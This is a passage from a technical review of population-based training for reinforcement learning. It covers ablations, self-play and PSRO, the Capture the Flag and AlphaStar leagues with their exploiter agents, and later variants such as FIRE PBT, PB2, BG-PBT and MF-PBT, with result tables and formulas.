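| Enduro | 1,838 / 1,958 | 1,881 / 2,213 | 2,079 / 2,228 | 2,166 / 2,292 |

With 10 members, PBT did worse than random search on Amidar and Ms Pacman. The deficit on Amidar may be chance, since it is smaller than the spread of ±400 between PBT runs. But PBT would be expected to struggle with a population this small, because the top fifth is only two networks and a mediocre network that scores well by luck can spread quickly.

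With 20 or more members, PBT won all 12 comparisons. PBT with 40 members also beat random search with 80 on every game, which is the best evidence in the paper that PBT can save compute. Jaderberg and colleagues consider 20 to 40 members enough for consistent gains and report diminishing returns beyond that. I see only partial support for this in the table, because on Gravitar and Enduro, going from 40 to 80 members added more than going from 20 to 40.

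### Copying weights, settings or both

Jaderberg and colleagues ran partial versions of PBT with 20 members on four DeepMind Lab levels to separate the effect of copying weights from that of searching hyperparameters. In one version, members copied and changed hyperparameters but kept their own weights. In another, they copied weights but kept their original hyperparameters.

| Level | Random search | Settings only | Weights only | Full PBT |
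|---|---|---|---|---|
| `emstm_non_match` | 42.6 | 14.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| `emstm_watermaze` | 27.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| `lt_horse_shoe_color` | 77.4 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 87.5 |
| `nav_maze_random_goal_01` | 82.2 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 96.1 |

Full PBT was best on three of the four levels and a close second on the other. On average across the levels, full PBT was 22% ahead of random search, the weights-only version was 5% ahead, and the settings-only version was 23% behind.

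In the two-worker toy problem, copying weights gave most of the gain, and Jaderberg and colleagues say the real problems behaved similarly. These numbers support that claim only weakly, since copying weights alone did worse than random search on two of the four levels. This may be because a member with far too high a learning rate can copy a good network and then ruin it. Copying settings alone has a different problem, since a learning rate that suits a well-trained agent may be too low for a beginner.

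Another experiment tested whether the whole schedule matters or only its final settings. On DeepMind Lab, using PBT's final settings throughout training gave worse results than full PBT. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) reports the same outcome with language models. But final settings are a poor choice for the whole of training. If PBT lowered the learning rate over time, an agent that starts with the final value learns slowly from the first step. The experiment therefore shows that the final settings can't replace the full schedule, but it doesn't show how much worse well-chosen constant settings would do.

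### How far to trust the comparisons

Random search with the same number of workers is a sensible control because, as *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) notes, the comparison isolates the effect of PBT's evolutionary process. But it does not show that PBT is the best use of the compute, because random search keeps training unpromising members to the end.

Later comparisons with early stopping were less favourable to PBT. *Provably Efficient Online Hyperparameter Optimization with Population-Based Bandits* (2020) tuned six settings of an image classifier on CIFAR-10. Over five runs, median accuracy was 84.4% for random search, 87.2% for PBT and 88.9% for ASHA, a version of successive halving for many machines. ASHA also beat PBT on a network for sequences in *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (2018). The CIFAR-10 test gave PBT a population of only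 four, and neither result establishes which method is better for reinforcement learning, where early scores are a poor guide to final performance.

A bigger worry is that Jaderberg and colleagues mention repeated runs only for Atari, and the DeepMind Lab scores look noisy. Doubling the random search from 20 to 40 members shouldn't lower its score, yet its score on `lt_horse_shoe_color` fell from 77.4 to 75.4. On `emstm_watermaze`, PBT scored about 37 with either population size, while random search went from 27.9 to 39.0. PBT's loss on that level with 40 members may therefore only be due to luck in the random search. Li and colleagues later repeated both methods and found that PBT's results varied less from run to run, which is some reassurance.

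Reporting the best member's score also introduces an upward bias. Suppose 40 agents are equally good and each has a standard deviation of 20 points per game. The highest ten-game average among them will be about 14 points too high by luck. Both columns of the first table report a best member, so some of this bias cancels when they are compared. It may not all cancel, because a PBT population ends up with many near-copies of its best agent, any of which could score highest by luck, while a random search may have only a few agents close to its best. Jaderberg and colleagues do not describe retesting the winners on new games.

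*Sample-Efficient Automated Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) handled its random-search baseline more carefully, retraining the winning configuration with ten new random seeds. The equivalent for PBT is to repeat the whole population run, because PBT produces a trained network that results from a series of copies made during the run.

### One common ancestor

Jaderberg and colleagues also drew family trees of two populations, one from the image experiment and one from Ms Pacman. In each, all the final members descended from a single initial network.

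This follows largely from the copying rule. When a member copies another, it replaces all its own weights, so its lineage ends. The number of initial networks with surviving descendants can therefore fall but never rise, and given enough rounds it reaches one.

A single line would probably have taken over the population even if the scores had been meaningless. This estimate is not from the paper. If nine of the 45 image networks, chosen at random, each copy one of nine others in every round, then about 13 of the 990 possible pairs of networks trace back to the same network one round earlier. At that rate, the most recent common ancestor of two randomly chosen networks is on average 76 rounds back, and that of the whole population is about twice as far back, or roughly 150 rounds. The run had 200 rounds, so the survival of a single line does not prove that its founder was exceptional.

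The trees show that several large families survived for a long time before one took over. They also show that almost every image network improved on its parent, whereas on Ms Pacman some changes of settings caused a sharp drop in score, even late in training. Jaderberg and colleagues see these drops as a sign of how unstable reinforcement learning is, and say PBT can correct them by replacing the damaged agent. This correction relies on copying whichever agent is currently ahead. In their December 2017 talk, they put a less greedy way of using the population first on their list of future work.

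## Populations of game players, 2017 to 2019

In the 2017 experiments, each member was scored separately. Computing a translation network's BLEU score, for example, did not involve the other 31 networks. When members play one another, a member's score also depends on who else is in the population. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always picks rock beats anyone who always picks scissors but loses to anyone who always picks paper.

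Progress is hard to measure when the members of a population play each other. One member's win is another's loss, so the average win rate stays at 50% whether the population gets better or worse. Researchers need outside opponents, such as scripted bots or people, to detect a change. PBT's copying step is also riskier, because it removes opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if scissors players are ahead and all the paper players copy them, nobody is left who beats rock, and the next rock player to appear can take over.

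Ratings only partly help. The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player a single number $r$ and predicts results from the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(r_A - r_B)/400}}$$

If A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, all three end up with the same rating. The formula then predicts a 50% chance of winning for each player in any pairing, even though the same player always wins.

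### Why self-play can cycle

In self-play, an agent trains against copies or relatives of itself that also learn. The simplest form uses only the latest copy. Suppose such an agent starts by always playing rock, and each round of training teaches it the best response to its latest copy. It switches to paper, then to scissors, and in the third round returns to rock. Each version beats the previous one in every game, so a researcher who compares only consecutive versions would see constant progress.

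A player who picks at random, with a one-third chance of each option, cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Both players using this strategy is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own.

Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, approaches the equilibrium by responding to all past versions equally instead of only to the last one. After rock and paper, the agent faces an opponent that plays each half the time. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, paper scores 0.5 on average, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so the agent picks paper again. It still cycles through the three moves, but more and more slowly, and each move's share of all its choices approaches one third.

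### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, put these methods into one scheme, called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). It starts with one policy per player, which acts at random, and then repeats four steps:

1. Play the policies against one another and record the average results in a payoff table.
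2. Use the table to compute a mixture $\sigma$, which gives each policy a probability.
3. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from $\sigma$.
4. Add the new policy to the set.

The opponents in step 3 don't learn, so the new policy trains in an environment that stays the same, and any reinforcement learning algorithm will do. In symbols, the new policy approximates

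$$\pi' = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{opp}} \sim \sigma}\big[U(\pi, \pi_{\text{opp}})\big]$$

where $U$ is the expected payoff. Older methods differ only in the mixture:

| Mixture | Method |
|---|---|
| Only the newest finished policy | Iterated best response, which cycles in rock-paper-scissors |
| All finished policies equally | Fictitious play |
| A Nash equilibrium of the payoff table | Double oracle |
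| Only the opponent that is still learning | Independent reinforcement learning |

Double oracle solves rock-paper-scissors quickly. Starting with only rock, it adds paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium between those two policies is to play only paper, and the next response is scissors. With all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new policy can improve on it. But in a large game, the method may have to add every strategy before it reaches an equilibrium.

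Each step of PSRO requires a whole training run, in which the new policy may have to relearn the basics. The payoff table also grows quickly, reaching 1,000 entries with three players and ten policies each. Lanctot and colleagues therefore built an approximate version that fixes the number of policies in advance and trains them in parallel.

They tested the parallel version of PSRO, with ten levels of policies, on a problem they had found in independent learners, which overfitted to their training partners. Two independent learners that trained together in a game of laser tag scored a combined 30.4 points. When the researchers paired agents from separate runs of the same experiment, the combined score averaged 20.0, a loss of 34%. With parallel PSRO, the loss was 5.5%. On a map where agents could see less of the game, the loss fell from 72% to 15%, and three levels were enough to reduce it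 to 25%. In a game of collecting apples, where agents hardly depend on one another, independent learners showed no loss.

The results in a small poker game were more mixed. At first, PSRO approached equilibrium faster than a neural-network version of fictitious play, but it levelled off and ended up easier to exploit. However, it won more against weak, fixed opponents.

PSRO keeps a population of opponents but, unlike PBT, does not copy weights between policies or perturb hyperparameters. It is still in use, and in one recent variant, *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), language models generate the policies.

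### Capture the Flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained a single population of 30 agents that copied one another, as in PBT, and also played as one another's teammates and opponents.

The game was a modified version of Quake III Arena, a first-person shooter from 1999. Two teams of two try to carry the flag from the other team's base to their own. Tagging an opponent sends that player back to base. Each game lasts five minutes on a randomly generated map. Each agent sees only the pixels on its screen and its game points. Each agent trained for about 450,000 games.

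For each game, the matchmaking program picked one agent at random and drew three others, favouring agents of similar strength. If $x$ is the first agent's chance of beating another agent according to their Elo ratings, the weight of that other agent is

$$w(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{(x - 0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the width of the curve. An equal opponent gets a weight of 1, one the agent beats 80% of the time gets 0.20, and one it beats 90% of the time gets 0.06. Agents learn more from evenly matched games because the results are unpredictable. The program then split the four agents into teams at random.

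The exploit rule also used Elo ratings. At intervals, the program compared each agent with another chosen at random and estimated how often two copies of one would beat two copies of the other. If the weaker agent's chance of winning was low enough, it copied the stronger one's weights, hyperparameters and internal rewards. Jaderberg and colleagues give the condition as a win probability below 70%. Read literally, this would make the weaker agent copy after every comparison, since its chance of winning is always below 50%. They probably mean that the stronger agent must be expected to win at least 70% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of about 74 points between the two agents' ratings.

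PBT tuned 13 internal rewards and eight hyperparameters, including the learning rate and the entropy cost. After a copy, each inherited value had a 5% chance of going up or down by 20%, except for a timing setting in the network's memory, which got a new random value. A copy therefore changed only about one value on average, whereas the perturb rule of 2017 changed every setting. The agent then had to play 1,000 games before it could change again.

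The internal rewards addressed a problem that tuning the learning rate cannot solve, which is that an agent takes 4,500 actions in a game and then learns only whether its team won. A self-play agent trained on that signal alone learned nothing. Designers usually add smaller rewards by hand, and Quake's own points system gives 6 for capturing a flag, 1 for picking it up and 2 for tagging an opponent who carries it. Jaderberg and colleagues fixed only whether each of the 13 events was good or bad, and drew the starting size of its reward at random from between 0.1 and 10. Reinforcement learning then maximized the internal rewards, while PBT selected agents for winning. These two objectives correspond to $\hat{Q}$ and $Q$ in the original algorithm.

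Early in the run, agents received a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the other team capture a flag both doubled.

### How much PBT contributed

Jaderberg and colleagues also trained simpler versions of the agent. One of their tests had no opponents at all, and two copies of an agent had five minutes to collect as many flags as they could:

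| Agent | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play, hand-set rewards | 9 |
| Population with PBT, hand-set rewards | 14 |
| Population with PBT, evolved rewards | 23 |
| The same, with a two-speed memory (the full agent) | 37 |
| Scripted bot, for comparison | 14 |

The first step, from 9 to 14, adds both PBT and varied opponents, because a self-play run trains a single agent with no other agent to copy or play. Nobody trained 30 agents that played one another without copying, so the experiment cannot separate the two benefits. The next step is easier to interpret because both versions have a population and PBT, and only the source of the rewards differs. The largest gain came from the design of the network.

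In real games, the self-play agent with hand-set rewards levelled off below the standard of strong human players. The full agent passed them after roughly 180,000 games and reached an Elo rating of nearly 1,600, according to a DeepMind post by Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), *Capture the Flag*.

In a tournament with 40 people, a team of two humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two agents. The agents' faster reactions and better aim explained part of this gap. They tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for humans, and hit 80% of the time, compared with 48% for humans. But strong human players still won only 21% of their games against agents trained with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds.

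The researchers then asked two professional games testers to look for a weakness in the agents. On randomly generated maps, the testers won only 25% of games, even after 12 hours of practice. On a single fixed map, they won consistently after six hours. They played exploratory games to learn the agents' preferred routes, drew maps of those routes, and coordinated their own runs to avoid them. None of the 30 agents in the training population had the job of looking for weaknesses. They all trained to win against whichever opponents they met, on maps that kept changing, and none could study a fixed pair of agents on a fixed map.

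### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind gave that job to some of the agents in AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program. In this strategy game, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each plays one of three races with different units. Strategies often beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that explores at random is very unlikely to find a good new strategy, because doing so may take thousands of correct steps.

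In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (November 2019), Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained networks to predict human actions in 971,000 recorded games. This imitation alone produced agents better than 84% of ranked players. Twelve learners then started from these networks and trained in a league for 44 days, each using 32 of Google's TPU chips. From time to time, each learner added a frozen copy of itself to the league as a new player, and by the end the league had almost 900 players.

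The learners had three roles:

| | Main agents (3) | Main exploiters (3) | League exploiters (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 35% current main agents, 50% all frozen players, 15% old main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Current main agents, with some games against their frozen copies while the exploiter is losing badly | All frozen players |
| When they add a frozen copy | At fixed intervals | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or at a time limit | On beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or at a time limit |
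| Reset to the imitation network | Never | After every frozen copy | After a quarter of frozen copies, on average |

Only the main agents, one for each race, went on to play humans.

With hundreds of frozen players, drawing opponents uniformly wastes most games on players the agent already beats. Vinyals and colleagues used prioritised fictitious self-play, which draws hard opponents more often. If $x_B$ is the agent's chance of beating player $B$, then

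$$P(\text{play } B) = \frac{(1 - x_B)^p}{\sum_C (1 - x_C)^p}$$

and a larger $p$ concentrates more of the games on the hardest players. With $p = 2$ and three possible opponents, the calculation looks like this:

| Chance of beating the opponent, $x$ | $(1-x)^2$ | Probability | $x(1-x)$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

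The last two columns show the alternative weight used for main exploiters and for struggling main agents. Like the matchmaking in Capture the Flag, it makes evenly matched opponents more likely to be chosen, because an agent that loses nearly every game learns little.

*An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023), which applied both league training and PSRO to simulated football, describes the main agent's goal in a league as beating everyone in the population. A PSRO policy instead responds to a subset chosen using game theory. The PSRO mixture can give no weight to a player outside the equilibrium, whereas a league keeps any player that still beats the main agent as a possible opponent.

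### The ladder and the ablations

The final AlphaStar agents played anonymously on StarCraft II's official server, with limits on their camera view and on how many actions they could take. Their ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, all in the Grandmaster league and above 99.8% of ranked players. Vinyals and colleagues note that anonymous games don't measure how well AlphaStar would do against someone who played it repeatedly, as testers had done with the Capture the Flag agents.

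They also compared ways of choosing opponents in a smaller setting, with one map, one race and only main agents. The last column gives each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training:

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Current agents only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past players equally | 1,143 | 69% |
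| Past players, hard ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half hard past players | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play made agents strong quickly, but they forgot how to beat some of their earlier versions. Training only against past players prevented most of this forgetting but left agents hundreds of Elo points weaker. An even mix of the two methods also limited forgetting, and its agents had a slightly higher Elo than those trained by self-play alone.

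Adding exploiters made a larger difference:

| League | Elo of main agents | Performance of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

The last column measures how well a league does against other leagues when each side plays its equilibrium mixture, so a league whose players share a weakness scores lower. The Elo gains may be somewhat inflated, because the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from a full AlphaStar run, and main agents trained with league exploiters had practised against that kind of player.

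### What AlphaStar kept of PBT

The final league assigned fixed roles and left out copy-and-perturb. Vinyals and colleagues write that the three types of agent differ only in which opponents they face, when they add frozen copies of themselves to the league, and how likely they are to reset. They describe no step that copies a strong learner's weights into a weak one or perturbs hyperparameters. A reset does overwrite one network with another, but it discards what an exploiter has learned and returns it to the imitation network, whereas PBT replaces a weaker network with a stronger one.

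An earlier version of AlphaStar was closer to PBT. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a January post, describes the agents that beat two professional players, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. These agents played only Protoss, on a single map, and could see all their visible units without moving a camera. New players in their league branched off from existing ones and inherited their trained weights, and training could adapt the hyperparameters that set each agent's objective. One agent might have to beat a particular rival, while another might have to beat a range of rivals and build more of a certain unit. But the original player stayed in the league as a frozen opponent, so branching did not overwrite a weak member as PBT does.

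| | Learners inherit weights from better members | Settings change during training | Frozen past opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSRO | No | No | Yes |
| Capture the Flag | Yes | Yes, by perturbation | No |
| AlphaStar, January 2019 | New players branch from existing ones | Yes, including objectives | Yes |
| AlphaStar, final version | No | None described | Yes |

Jaderberg and colleagues call population-based multi-agent learning a foundation of AlphaStar. This is a fair account of where the ideas came from, since several people worked on both projects, but AlphaStar's Grandmaster result is not evidence that the 2017 algorithm works.

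### Exploiters as a search for adversarial strategies

A main exploiter is trained only to beat the current main agents. It can rely on a risky early attack that any prepared opponent would defeat, because it never faces prepared opponents. It searches for an adversarial strategy, one that works because of a specific weakness in its target, and is rewarded when the target loses. Resetting the exploiter after each success makes it more likely to find a different weakness next time. League exploiters do the same against the whole league, looking for strategies that no player in it can beat.

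The league then turns the discovery into training data. Suppose it contains 100 old players that the main agent beats 90% of the time, and a new frozen exploiter that it beats only 30% of the time. With $p = 2$, the old players have a combined weight of 1.00 and the exploiter has a weight of 0.49, so the main agent meets the exploiter in about a third of its prioritised games, compared with about 1% under uniform sampling. As the main agent learns to beat the exploiter, the exploiter's weight falls and the main agent plays other opponents more often.

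The results suggest that main agents became harder to exploit, as main exploiters had less success as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles in the league involving at least one exploiter, but only around 200 among main agents. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, while the exploiters' specialised strategies beat one another in cycles.

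However, the exploiters' failure to find a weakness does not prove that none exists. Each exploiter started from the imitation network and had limited time, so a weakness that takes longer to find, or that is far from anything humans do, could survive all 44 days. DeepMind suggested in January 2019 that league training might help make AI systems safer and more robust in general. Other researchers have since trained adversaries against robot controllers and language models, whose failures matter more than lost games.

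The main obstacle to training exploiters is the amount of computation they need. Nine of AlphaStar's 12 learners were exploiters, none of which produced an agent for the ladder. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a smaller reimplementation, found that a single exploiter training period of the original length would take more than ten days on its hardware. It switched to exploiters that kept supplying opponents of about the main agent's strength. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) also looked for a way to train exploiters with less data. The training pool for *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a poker agent, contains a league of strong players, a buffer of the agent's own past versions, and hand-written players with deliberate flaws, but no learning exploiters.

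## Later versions that address greedy selection and cost

PBT copies the members that score best at the moment of comparison, without considering whether other settings would improve the score later. Jaderberg and colleagues already called the method greedy in 2017. The learning rate is the clearest example. A high rate makes fast progress but keeps the weights bouncing around good values. Lowering it improves the score immediately but slows further progress.

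### A lower learning rate that wins on Monday

In this invented example, a network's loss is the sum of its remaining distance to good weights and a penalty for bouncing. At the high learning rate, the distance halves every day and the penalty is 0.20. At the low rate, the distance shrinks by a tenth every day and the penalty is 0.02. Every network starts on Monday morning with a distance of 0.40 and the high-rate penalty, for a loss of 0.60.

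| Evening | High rate all week | Low rate all week | High rate until Thursday, then low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.400 | 0.380 | 0.400 |
| Tuesday | 0.300 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Wednesday | 0.250 | 0.312 | 0.250 |
| Thursday | 0.225 | 0.282 | 0.225 |
| Friday | 0.213 | 0.256 | 0.043 |

On Monday evening the low-rate network is slightly ahead, so PBT copies it over the high-rate one. If PBT had compared them on Tuesday instead, the high rate would have won. PBT doesn't recover from this mistake. Whenever two networks start the day from the same weights and the distance is below 0.45, the low rate gives the better score that evening. So a member that goes back to the high rate on Tuesday is behind by evening, and PBT overwrites it. The population ends the week with a loss of 0.256, which is worse than keeping the learning rate fixed and six times the loss of the best schedule in the table.

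*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* calls this hyperparameter collapse and describes a case where a PBT population was learning to make a simulated humanoid run. The population's learning rate fell early, and its reward stopped improving after 340 million steps. The task has strong local optima, such as running on one leg, and an agent that leaves one loses a lot of reward before it can find anything better.

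Copying weights can also hurt performance when the settings stay fixed. In another experiment from the same paper, 32 agents with identical, fixed settings copied only weights from one another. On some tasks they finished behind 32 agents that never copied, because the copies had settled around the same solution. On two other tasks, copying helped, but the gain disappeared once PBT also changed the settings.

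### Rewarding the rate of improvement

*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (FIRE PBT), by Dalibard and Jaderberg, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper, proposes a remedy that splits the population into sub-populations. One selects on the current score, as greedily as ordinary PBT. A parent sub-population searches for settings that suit the earlier part of training, and its members' fitness depends on how quickly their weights improve when trained with the greedy sub-population's settings.

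Extra workers, called evaluators, measure this:

1. An evaluator copies the weights of a parent member.
2. It takes the hyperparameters of the best member in the greedy sub-population.
3. It trains with this combination and records the scores. The faster they rise, the higher the parent's fitness.
4. If the evaluator is improving significantly faster than that greedy member did, the greedy member copies the evaluator's weights.

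In the week-long example above, the parent sub-population would hold the high-rate networks. One of them has a loss of 0.250 on Wednesday evening. When an evaluator trains it at the low rate for a day, the loss drops to 0.065. Over the same day, the loss of the network that has used the low rate since Monday goes from 0.312 to 0.282. The evaluator's result therefore shows the value of the high-rate weights, which can't be seen from their own score.

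A network with bad weights often improves fast because it has more left to gain, so the program has to compare curves from the same score. It finds where the lower curve first reaches the starting score of the higher one, follows both for the same number of steps from that score, and compares the best scores they reach. The method assumes that, of two networks with similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will end up better.

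Dalibard and Jaderberg tested this on ImageNet, tuning only the learning rate. They ran each method five times, then trained a new network from scratch along the best schedule it had found:

| Method | Workers | Test accuracy of the retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned schedule, with random search over its overall scale | 50 | 76.6% |
| PBT | 50 | 71.7% |
| FIRE PBT | 50 | 76.5% |
| FIRE PBT | 22 | 76.0% |

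The first three rows use equal numbers of workers, although 18 of FIRE PBT's 50 were evaluators. Greedy selection lowered PBT's result by about five percentage points, and FIRE PBT recovered nearly all of that with fewer than half the workers. It did not beat the hand-tuned schedule, which warms up for five passes through the data and then cuts the learning rate tenfold at passes 30, 60 and 80. One training run took about 4 TPU core-days and a population of 50 took 200, so the method makes sense for problems where nobody has worked out such a schedule.

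FIRE PBT also learned faster and reached higher returns than PBT and random search on two simulated walking tasks. Each method again used 50 workers, but had only three runs. For these experiments, Dalibard and Jaderberg had to set a minimum training time before evaluation, which they chose by looking at how long the child sub-population took to settle. This adds a little hand tuning, though the method removes some elsewhere.

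### Choosing settings with a model

Few laboratories can spare 50 workers, and in a small population, multiplying settings by 0.8 or 1.2 explores very little. A poor starting range may then leave every member far from useful settings. *Provably Efficient Online Hyperparameter Optimization with Population-Based Bandits* introduced PB2, which keeps PBT's copying step but chooses the new settings with a Gaussian process, a statistical model used in Bayesian optimisation.

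After each interval, PB2 records every member's settings, the time, and how much its score improved. The model predicts the next improvement for any setting. Because good settings change during training, old records should count for less, and the model gives two rounds $i$ and $j$ the correlation

$$k_{\text{time}}(i, j) = (1 - \omega)^{|i - j|/2}$$

PB2 estimates $\omega$ from the data. At $\omega = 0$, an old result is as informative as a new one, and at $\omega = 1$, it carries no information. With $\omega = 0.1$, a result from ten rounds ago has a correlation of 0.59 with a current one.

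The new setting is the one that maximises

$$\mu(x) + \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x)$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted improvement, $\sigma$ the uncertainty and $\beta$ a number that sets how much the search values uncertainty. When several members need settings at once, PB2 chooses them one after another and lowers $\sigma$ around each choice before making the next, so that the members spread out. It can do this before any results come in, because the uncertainty of a Gaussian process depends on where the measurements are and not on their outcomes.

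PB2 comes with a guarantee about regret, the improvement lost by not choosing the best setting in each round:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[f_t(x_t^*) - f_t(x_t)\big]$$

Here $f_t(x)$ is the gain in score from one more interval with setting $x$, and $x_t^*$ is the setting with the largest gain. In a population, $f_t(x_t)$ is the best gain among the members. The theorem bounds $R_T$ from above with high probability. Under favourable conditions $R_T$ grows more slowly than $T$, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

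The proof assumes that settings vary continuously within fixed limits and that gains behave like a smooth random function drawn from the model. The guarantee is strongest when this function hardly changes over time ($\omega$ close to 0), but the best settings then also stay nearly the same, so a schedule helps least. If each round is unrelated to the last, regret can grow in proportion to $T$, and the guarantee is no longer useful.

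The guarantee also doesn't prevent greedy selection, because $f_t$ counts only the gain over the next interval. On Monday the low learning rate gains 0.220 and the high rate 0.200, so a search with zero regret would choose the low rate every day and finish at 0.256. The argument that low regret means a high final score assumes that earlier settings don't affect each round's possible gains, but in the example Monday's learning rate changes the gains possible on Tuesday.

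What PB2 does improve is the use of a small population. The table shows the median best reward over ten runs on simulated control tasks. In each row, all methods had the same total number of training steps:

| Task | Members | Random search | ASHA | PBT | PB2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BipedalWalker | 4 | 234 | 236 | 223 | 276 |
| LunarLander | 4 | 161 | 213 | 159 | 235 |
| Hopper | 4 | 1,638 | 1,819 | 1,492 | 2,346 |
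| InvertedDoublePendulum | 4 | 8,094 | 7,899 | 8,893 | 8,179 |
| BipedalWalker | 8 | 240 | 255 | 277 | 291 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 175 | 231 | 247 | 275 |

(To use up the same budget, ASHA started 18 agents against populations of four and 48 against populations of eight, and stopped most of them early.)

With four members, PBT performed worse than random search on three of the four tasks, while PB2 beat random search on all four. With eight members, PB2's advantage over PBT was much smaller. With 16, both methods solved BipedalWalker, and PB2's only advantage was solving it sooner. PB2's model seems to compensate for having fewer members, so it helps most when the population is small.

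PB2 also helps when the starting range of a hyperparameter is poorly chosen. In one test, the batch size (the amount of experience used for each update) could vary from 5,000 to 200,000 steps. At the upper end, a single update used a fifth of all the training data. PB2 scored 203 on BipedalWalker in this test, whereas PBT scored −12.

PB2's model starts with no data on every new task. *Meta-Learning Population-Based Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives it data from other environments beforehand, and the best of the paper's four variants outperformed PB2 in two families of environments.

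### Changing the network during training

Like the original algorithm, FIRE PBT and PB2 cannot change the number of layers in a network. *Bayesian Generational Population-Based Training* (Wan, Lu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this limit by using distillation, in which a new network learns to reproduce the outputs of an old one. The two networks can have different shapes because only their outputs need to match.

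Their method, BG-PBT, divides training into generations. Within a generation it works much like PB2, except that a weak member copies the strong member's architecture along with its weights, and typically one or two architectures have taken over by the end. When the score stagnates, a new generation starts with fresh networks of various widths and depths. Each of them learns from one of the best old agents by minimising

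$$\alpha_{RL} L_{RL} + \alpha_V \lVert V_{\text{old}} - V_{\text{new}} \rVert + \alpha_\pi D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{new}})$$

The first term is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss. The second compares the two networks' predictions of future reward, and the third compares the probabilities they give to actions. The last two terms fade to zero over the generation, after which the new agent learns only from its own rewards.

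BG-PBT searches 15 settings, nine for training and six for the architecture. A Gaussian process works poorly with so many, so BG-PBT limits its search to a region around the best current configuration. The region grows when configurations chosen from it do well and shrinks when they fail.

Wan and colleagues compared the methods on seven simulated tasks with eight members and 150 million steps each. BG-PBT beat PBT and PB2 on all seven. On HalfCheetah, for example, it scored 13,450 points, against 8,455 for PBT and 8,629 for PB2. BG-PBT used additional steps for distillation, but it stayed ahead in a further test with its training budget roughly halved. It also beat conventional Bayesian optimisation on five tasks, although that method trained 50 agents to the end and used up to six times as much compute.

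Random search matched or beat PBT and PB2 on four of the seven tasks. Wan and colleagues attribute this to greedy copying in a small population and argue that BG-PBT avoids it by starting each generation with new networks. Architecture search added almost 4,000 points on HalfCheetah, but on Humanoid the version without it scored higher, 10,359 to 9,171. On Fetch, the published hand-tuned settings scored 14.0 against BG-PBT's 9.4, although in a different software implementation.

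### How often to compare

In the example with two learning rates, PBT would have chosen correctly if it had compared them on Tuesday instead of Monday. A longer interval between comparisons lets selection take more of a choice's later effects into account. However, it also means that weak members keep using machine time and the schedule has fewer chances to change. If the interval is longer than the run, no comparison takes place and PBT becomes random search.

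Despite this, most papers on PBT variants gave the interval without explaining the choice. The default in Ray is 60 seconds of training, which would mean about 10,000 rounds of selection in a one-week run.

*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* measured how a conventional interval between comparisons affects PBT over a long run. PBT and random search each trained 32 agents for a billion steps, with seven runs per method, and PBT compared its members every million steps. The paper's proposed method, MF-PBT, used the same number of agents and steps.

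| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion | PBT, 1 billion | MF-PBT, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

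After a billion steps, PBT was behind random search on four of five tasks, although it looked fine after 50 million. On Walker2D, it barely improved over the last 950 million steps. PB2 also fell behind random search in the long run, as one would expect if its model only improves the accuracy of greedy choices. The experiment tuned the learning rate and the entropy cost because both are prone to collapse, so other hyperparameters might suffer less.

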